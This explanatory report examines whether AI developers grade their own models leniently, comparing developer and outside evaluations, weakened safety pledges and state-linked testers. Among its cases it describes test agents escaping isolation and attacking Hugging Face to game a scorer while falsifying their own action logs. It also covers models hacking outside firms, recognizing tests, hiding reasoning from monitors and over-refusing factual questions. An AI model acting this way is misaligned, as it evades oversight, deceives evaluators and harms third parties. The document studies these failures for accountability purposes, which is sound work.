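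About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure makes the revisions sound worse than they were, because it excludes 173 commitments that the companies added. With additions included, a little under half of all changes were weakenings. When companies published an account of the revision, they left out 30% of the changes and described another 34% only in general terms. In these accounts, 70% of weakenings were missing or vague, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write such accounts may simply be proudest of what they added.

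Developers often removed the numbers from their thresholds. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to be a model "substantially accelerating" AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. DeepMind then removed the doubling and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Although the doubling was only an example, it gave outsiders something to check, and without it DeepMind alone decides what "substantially" means.

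A company may also decide that a new evaluation isn't due. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the findings of the watchdog group the Midas Project, Google first said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had done further tests and found the model safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

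### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most disputed revision is to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was first published in 2023 and tied required safeguards to levels of AI ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 without that commitment.

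Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. Third, no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND wrote that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

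The company also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, but that this would have defeated the purpose. It now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. It also promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and its models at the time didn't require a review.

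Critics thought Anthropic had abandoned a promise once it became burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the abandoned commitments include one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Gallagher points out that researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their own promises to pause.

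Anthropic was open about its main decision but less open about the details. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in version 3.0: 56 weakenings, removals or moves to other documents, 4 strengthenings and 26 additions. Anthropic's account didn't mention 27 of these changes even in general terms, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit for most revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

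Holden Karnofsky helped design the original policy and supported the revision. Gallagher quotes his explanation that the old rules put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the abilities in question. If it had concluded otherwise, it might have had to slow down while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky doesn't believe that this pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgments, but he gives an insider's description of the incentive that economists assume in their models of lenient assessors.

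He treats this pressure as a reason to remove the automatic consequence. It is at least as good a reason to have someone else do the measuring, which would protect the result and keep the consequence. But that would not address Anthropic's point about rivals, because even an honest tester might still have forced Anthropic to stop alone.

### Is anything bunched under a limit?

When industrial plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors, reported dust levels clustered just below the legal limit. The closest parallel in AI comes from xAI. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time,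 just below the limit.

The 49% score looks suspicious, but a single score isn't proof. xAI may have trained the model to lie less until it passed, which is the purpose of a limit. GPT-6 Astra also came fairly close to the threshold on one biology test, but there are too few such scores to tell whether they cluster. Most AI thresholds aren't numerical, so scores can't cluster just below them. Any leniency there would show up in the developer's judgment that a model hadn't reached the threshold.

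A developer that sets its own risk limit also has less need to bias its test results, because it can change the limit instead. xAI's draft framework, from February 2025, had specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published the final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence but not xAI's reasons. xAI didn't break its own rules, because the draft wasn't yet in force.

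### When developers say a threshold may have been crossed

Developers sometimes report that their own models might be dangerous, which they would not do if they always skewed their results to make models look safe. Anthropic says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It has used its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, since May 2025. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity in February 2026, the first model to get that rating, and later rated Astra Critical. Wan and colleagues note that several companies have said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level.

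These declarations are evidence against the simplest theory of lenient self-assessment, but how much a declaration requires of the developer seems to matter. Anthropic says it could put its third level of safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". It expected that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone, and it rewrote the policy before its models required them. OpenAI accepted the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex but disputed which safeguards that rating required. Critics thought the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

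This roughly fits the prediction that bias will be strongest where a bad score triggers a burdensome obligation. Astra fits less well, because OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release. With so few cases, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

A precautionary declaration also leaves it unclear whether the model has the dangerous ability, although it is useful for the public to know that the developer couldn't rule it out. If the declaration turns out to be wrong, the developer loses little credibility, since companies are rarely blamed for being too careful. A wrong finding that a model did not cross a threshold puts the public at greater risk, so that kind of finding most needs to be checked.

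### Problems with the graders

All these reviews depend on what companies choose to write down. Stelling and colleagues point out that these reviews may therefore overrate companies that break their promises and underrate those that do more than they publish. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a system card. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are true. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

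Candour can also make a company look worse. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside tests related to its internal use of a model. It said it had finished the outside tests only after using the model widely inside the company, and the institute criticised it for this. Companies that didn't answer avoided that criticism. Similarly, Zhu could calculate what share of changes went unmentioned only for companies that published an account of their revisions, so xAI, which published none, has no score on this measure. Companies usually do lose marks for silence in the other reviews, so they can't earn a good grade by withholding information, but they can give critics less to quote.

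The graders have interests and opinions too. The institute takes donations and runs campaigns about AI. Its 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it's safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Some of its reviewers lead advocacy groups, and it keeps their individual grades confidential. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and change, whereas the three highest-ranked companies keep their flagship models closed. Mistral's complaint may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why the company had no safety framework.

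Some graders have ties to the companies they grade. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that it later ranked third out of twelve. Its researchers disclosed this in a footnote and published the reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Some of Reuel's co-authors had worked on models or evaluations that the study covered.

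Zhu's study has a newer kind of conflict, because Anthropic is one of the companies it covers and Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the checks that didn't involve Zhu. The results don't look favourable to Anthropic, since they include the long list of weakened commitments in version 3.0. But no other person coded the changes independently, and a second check by another developer's models would have taken little effort.

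## Cases where a developer and an outsider tested the same model

In Gujarat, engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spot as the auditors, so a large gap between the two readings was hard to explain without dishonest reporting. In the published comparisons of AI models, a developer and an outsider tested the same model, or nearly the same one, but usually in different ways. If the developer's control biases results, the outsider should find the model less useful and more dangerous than the developer did. But different methods, or a tester who tried harder, could produce the same gap.

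### One set of puzzles, two scores

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves their private reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that thezvi quoted.

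ARC Prize ran both tests, so OpenAI could not have skewed either result. Astra scored at least 96.7% on the adapted set-up at every level of reasoning effort, while its scores on the standard one ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The gap comes from the difference in method, and memory seems to matter most.

OpenAI had argued for its own settings before Astra came out. Two OpenAI employees describe in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) their surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple games. They found that the standard set-up deleted the model's reasoning after every move, and eventually its oldest moves too. When they fixed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's products use the same two settings, so the higher score better reflects the performance customers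 get.

ARC Prize largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its co-founder, François Chollet, said general settings available to every customer are fair if testers report them and the cost, but set-ups built for the benchmark are not. He admitted that letting each developer use different settings makes comparisons less equal. Critics in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gave this more weight because rival developers can't use OpenAI's features. The higher score is probably more useful for deciding whether to use Astra, and the lower one for comparing it with other companies' models.

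OpenAI chose to advertise the higher of two accurate scores to customers. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company wrote that the model "saturates" the test with 99.9%.

OpenAI's staff also had a reason to investigate a score that made their model look weak, and the score tripled as a result. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities gives a developer no such reason, even though better settings might raise that score too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that its own test results also depend on effort. When AISI raised the limit on how much computing power a model could use, the model's measured ability changed.

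### Twenty-seven private entries

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the operators let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best score from 27 variants is like a polluting plant submitting only its lowest reading. If all 27 variants were equally good and the random error in a score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average, even if every voter was honest. The researchers checked that such errors occur by submitting two identical copies of a model, which got different scores.

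In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place on LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks models by user votes. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not release it for download. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had labeled the first version experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that the model was customized. Meta chose which version voters saw, and that choice explains most of the gap between the two rankings.

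LMArena argued that a developer who submits more variants isn't treating others unfairly. This has some merit, because variants differ in quality and trying many is a reasonable way to find a good one. But the winning score will still be partly luck unless it is recalculated from new votes. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking, though that doesn't affect the count of Meta's entries.

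### The mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI produced with OpenAI's money. Epoch revealed the funding only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch kept some back to check whether it had.

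OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a math benchmark built by Epoch AI. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch listed several innocent explanations for the difference, though it looks like what a critic of the funding would have expected. OpenAI might have given the model better tools or more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems (180 for OpenAI, 290 for Epoch). The models also differed, because OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for ordinary use. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, from a run with less computing power, that was close to Epoch's later result. OpenAI had published both scores and publicized the higher one, as it did with ARC-AGI-3.

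The case gives little evidence that OpenAI cheated, and none that Epoch favored its funder, since Epoch published the lower score. It mostly damaged trust, because people who learn late that a company paid for a test and could see the answers will doubt the company's score even if it is right. The dispute no longer matters for judging what models can do, because OpenAI reports that Astra solves 98% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

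### Rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Each company gave the other ordinary customer access with some protections relaxed. Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, each had an interest in making the other look bad, the opposite of the interest a company has when it tests itself. Both still reported strengths as well as weaknesses. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude was very good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but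 less good than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some other kinds of manipulation. Claude also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of factual tests, which reduced its errors but made it less useful.

The results are fairly convincing because each company praised a rival, but each also knew that the other was evaluating it at the same time, so both had good reason to soften their criticism. The exchange also doesn't measure how lenient either company is toward itself, because Anthropic did not repeat OpenAI's tests of o3 and OpenAI did not repeat Anthropic's tests of Claude. Each company used its own tests, and the two sets covered different behavior.

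### A severe rating that outsiders supported

The best-documented case of agreement concerns hacking. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity before releasing it in September. One way to reach this level under OpenAI's framework is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

AISI's December test comes close to this. The institute took five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The institute gave the models a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the test wasn't simply easy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute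 had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

OpenAI controlled access here because only it could supply the models with their safeguards disabled. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI later pointed out that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections. Those protections are relevant to how dangerous the product is, but not to the rating, which concerns what the model could do without safeguards.

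Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations about the test. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance might have improved the results, and AISI regards them as a minimum. On balance, the test strongly supports the Critical rating but does not prove that Astra could break into a well-defended company.

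Irregular's results were more mixed. In its tests against real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite. OpenAI could have used the Elite result to justify giving Astra the lower rating, but it relied instead on its own evidence that Astra could attack well-protected systems.

AISI's tests also show how quickly an outsider's tests go out of date. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through an older simulated network with weaker defenses, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

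### Does Astra break the rules less often?

OpenAI and AISI seem to disagree about Astra's behavior. OpenAI called it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" at launch, and wrote in its safety overview that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. On September 28, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out one kind of unauthorized attack, aimed at software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

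OpenAI, the developer, gave the more reassuring account, as one would expect from a conflict of interest, but both findings can be true. OpenAI described an average over many situations, while AISI built situations that might prompt a model to do one particular thing. A more capable model may also go further in such a simulation than a weaker model with the same tendencies, because it is less likely to get stuck. To settle the matter, each side would have to run the other's tests.

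OpenAI had already become more cautious by then. On September 9, six days after the launch, it added two points to the system card that readers would have needed on the day of release. The revised card says that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and it explains which tests OpenAI built after training the model.

### Searching for weak points

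In two other cases, outsiders looked for flaws in a developer's defenses. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but further work showed otherwise. OpenAI published this itself in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), although the finding was unflattering because the product was already on sale.

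The other case is METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026. METR (2026) reported several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't found, some of which Anthropic had since fixed, and concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received a 26-page account, but only some METR staff could read it, in redacted form. METR published more of the findings in May.

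Both gaps seem to come from effort and skill. Anthropic and OpenAI employ good security engineers, but a fresh specialist with a few weeks and a single task will usually find something they missed. We therefore can't learn much about bias from these cases. Further searching can only add to the list of known flaws, so an outsider's results would make the model look worse than the developer's did even if the developer had been honest.

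METR's broader conclusions were less favorable to the companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that the participating developers' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human permission. METR also suggested that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds, a graver conclusion than Anthropic drew from the same evidence. The two differed more in judgment than in measurement, as the research on auditors would lead one to expect.

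### Two accounts of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Copies of the models, working as agents, got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could examine. The investigators couldn't question the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had cut off access to it after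 the incident.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Some had also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had got each answer, but OpenAI had never switched that check on.

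The outsiders' account is more worrying, because a model that tries to deceive its graders is harder to test than one that steals the answers. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have been hiding this, since it supplied the transcripts and based its own report partly on the outsiders' work. The accounts differ mostly because Wijk and colleagues spent their time on the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI's report was mostly about how the breach happened and what the company would change.

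Access affected what the outsiders could find. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. They objected that this was incomplete, and by the third visit they had about 1,300. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a project's name was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, they would have published a less detailed report with at least one basic mistake.

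Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on OpenAI's own product. The AI agents that read the transcripts for them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on that model. The researchers noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

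In a footnote, they wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Assessors rarely describe this pressure, the V in the earlier inequality, so openly.

OpenAI's own report contains the facts most embarrassing to its management. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alarm on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, made some fixes and resumed testing on July 7. The worst of the attack was from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI didn't realize that its models were responsible until July 20. By then Hugging Face had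 announced the break-in, and OpenAI had contacted it as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Wijk and colleagues could not check any of this, because OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and plans for improvement were outside their remit. The only account of OpenAI's conduct is the company's own. It is fairly frank, but Forlini notes that it leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

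### Bad news that companies published themselves

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody noticed at the time.

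Freedman and Hadfield, who want Congress to license independent verifiers, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Hugging Face had already disclosed the July intrusion and was investigating it, so OpenAI would have seriously risked exposure by keeping quiet. Anthropic's risk was much smaller, which makes its disclosure better evidence of honesty, although it came when another company had just taken most of the criticism.

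OpenAI has also acted on bad results. Live Science reports that the company abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

Outside testers have had similar accidents. In August, two of them reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to compromise other organizations' systems during tests and had sometimes succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of the testers, AISI, documented 19 such actions. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI has no product to sell and made much the same mistake as the developers, so the developers' failures to contain their models need not result from a conflict of interest.

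### When the model recognizes the test

A second test of a model is useful only if the model doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. The developer's tests will find misbehavior 1% of the time. An independent tester will also find 1%, which will seem to confirm the developer's result even though the real rate is ten times higher.

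This possibility isn't remote, because Astra's outputs often expressed suspicion of Apollo's tests. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes hide its reasoning from monitors when testers instructed it to. Similarly low rates of misbehavior in the developer's and the outsider's tests are therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. A high rate is more informative, whoever finds it. A successful attack on a simulated network is also more informative, because the model can't succeed without the necessary skills.

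### Thirteen comparisons

The cases above make thirteen comparisons, if the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic counts as two.

| Model and test | Developer's result or preferred set-up | Outsider's result or neutral set-up | Who controlled access | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 38.3% | 13.3% | Open to anyone | Method |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | OpenAI held the model, ARC Prize the games | Method |
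| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 70.3% | The same | Method |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena | 2nd | 32nd | Meta chose the version | A special version |
| o3, FrontierMath | About 25% | About 10% | OpenAI until release | Version, problems and computing power |
| OpenAI's 2025 models, Anthropic's tests | No matching test | Reasoning models good, others mixed | OpenAI | Can't tell |
| Claude 4 models, OpenAI's tests | No matching test | Mixed | Anthropic | Can't tell |
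| GPT-6 Astra, hacking | Critical | Supports Critical | OpenAI | No clear gap |
| GPT-6 Astra, breaking restrictions | Less than GPT-5.6 Sol overall | More than earlier models in one simulation | Unclear | Probably method |
| ChatGPT Agent, security | Flaws missed | Two new flaws | OpenAI | Effort and skill |
| Anthropic's monitoring of agents | Low risk of sabotage | New weaknesses, main claims intact | Anthropic | Effort and skill |
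| Anthropic's research threshold | Not crossed | Plausibly crossed | Anthropic | Judgment |
| Hugging Face breach, agents' motive | To find useful material | To fool the scorer | OpenAI | Effort |

All five usefulness scores fall in the predicted direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because three of them come from one test and have the same cause, and the other two involve different versions of the model. There is no good evidence in any of the five cases that a developer misreported a measurement. In each case, the developer had several honestly obtained numbers to choose from and publicized a flattering one.

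Outsiders reached a more worrying conclusion than the developer in five of the eight safety comparisons, roughly agreed with the developer in one, and found nothing that points either way in two. Two of the five were searches for weak points, which were almost certain to produce a more worrying conclusion. Of the other three, one is a disagreement over how to interpret the same evidence, and another may disappear if both sides run the same test. The direction of the differences fits the theory, but the cases are too few and too different to show how large any bias is, or whether it is larger in evaluations of danger than in evaluations of usefulness.

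These cases are not a random sample either. In most of the safety comparisons, the developer chose the outside tester. OpenAI's contract terms, printed in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), require testers to get its written approval before they publish, which probably keeps some disagreements from becoming public. News coverage biases the sample the other way, because it picks up large gaps between the two sets of results, while confirmations stay in an appendix. The thirteen cases are also not a complete count, since there are other outside tests, such as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

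None of the thirteen cases includes the most useful comparison, in which a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability and an outsider then repeats the same test on the same version.

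## Government bodies that build, promote and test AI models

A government could run the comparison that those cases lack, because it doesn't depend on a developer for repeat business and can require access by law. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, argues that publicly accountable bodies should do more where companies and hired testers both have other incentives. The paper lists independence as an advantage of government institutes and high cost as a disadvantage, but it doesn't list the risk that a government wants its own industry to do well. Brundage and colleagues allow for this risk when they ask for auditors free from "commercial or political influence".

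Ownership records and official mandates are enough to document a state-linked evaluator's conflict of interest, but proving leniency requires comparing its scores with a neutral tester's. Suppose a neutral tester gives a home model 60 and a foreign model 50 on a test of usefulness. If the state's tester reports 66 and 50, it has favored the home model, and if it reports 60 and 44, it has been harsh on the foreign one. Without the neutral scores, a reader can't detect either bias. Even with them, a reader who sees only the gap between the state tester's two scores can't tell which happened, because the gap is 16 points in both cases.

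### States that build models and test them

In China, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both build models and run public testing platforms, OpenCompass and FlagEval respectively. These platforms also test other developers' models. In January 2024 OpenCompass ranked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo above the leading Chinese models, which is evidence against crude favoritism. However, that ranking is old and measured usefulness rather than danger. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory tested Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities, using warning levels it had helped to write. No model crossed the highest level, so the results can't show whether the laboratory would have treated a failing Chinese model differently.

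Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company can assess itself or hire an outside body, and the administration's local offices also run tests. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content. The administration publishes the names of approved services but not their scores, so outsiders can't compare how it treats state-backed and private developers.

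The private developers may also have state support. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the free release of Chinese models a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. The committee wants to build up an American alternative, so it has a reason to emphasize the state's role.

In Saudi Arabia, the Saudi Data and AI Authority writes national AI guidelines and enforces the data protection law. It also built ALLaM, an Arabic language model. In 2025 ALLaM passed to Humain, a company set up by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. This formally separated the builder from the rule-maker, but Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain and the Authority. Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026 and became a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).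 A Saudi official assessing xAI's models would therefore be judging a company in which the state had invested.

The Russian state owns just over half of the bank Sber, which builds the GigaChat models. Sber's researchers also helped create MERA, a set of tests for models that work in Russian. An alliance of Russian technology companies publishes MERA, which is open to foreign models. The answers are secret, which makes cheating harder, but Sber still influenced what the tests measure.

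### Testers with a national industry to promote

The American and British governments don't own a frontier developer, but both want the industry to succeed.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its mandate. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* makes CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI tests models for risks such as hacking and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It must also protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure "US dominance" of international AI standards. These duties can conflict, because a foreign regulator could quote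 any CAISI finding that an American model was unsafe to justify restricting it.

The US Department of Commerce also decides who may buy advanced American chips. It has allowed Humain and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia chips each, saying this would promote "continued American AI dominance". So the department approves chip sales to an xAI shareholder while its testing center evaluates xAI's models.

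In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which is better access than most private testers get. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives. But the only evaluations that President Trump's AI Action Plan orders CAISI to publish are those of Chinese frontier models. The public learned from OpenAI about two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent.

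AISI, the British institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment. Google DeepMind, the closest Britain has to its own frontier developer, is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. In 2025 the government signed nonbinding agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their models in public services. OpenAI's agreement also covers possible investment in data centers and sharing technical information with AISI. Ministers who want data centers are therefore seeking investment from a company whose models AISI needs to access early.

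UK AISI has still published unflattering findings, including that Astra took malicious actions outside the simulated hacking exercises. It has tested models since November 2023, and two years later it released its first public analysis of trends in the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Tester | Who runs and funds it | The state's tie to developers | What it publishes | Has it marked down a home model? |
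|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass, China | Shanghai AI Laboratory, with state backing | The laboratory builds models | Rankings | Yes, below GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 |
| FlagEval, China | Beijing Academy of AI, with state backing | The academy builds models | Rankings | Unclear |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Central government | The state backs developers | Names of approved services | Unknown |
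| Saudi Data and AI Authority | Saudi government | It built ALLaM, and the sovereign fund set up Humain | Rules and guidelines | Unknown |
| MERA, Russia | An alliance of companies that includes Sber | The state owns just over half of Sber | Rankings | Unclear |
| CAISI, US | Commerce Department | The department promotes AI exports | Mainly evaluations of Chinese models | It found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI disclosed |
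| AISI, UK | Science and technology department | Partnerships with American developers | Many of its findings | No state-owned developer, but it has criticized American models |

### American and Chinese models on the same tests

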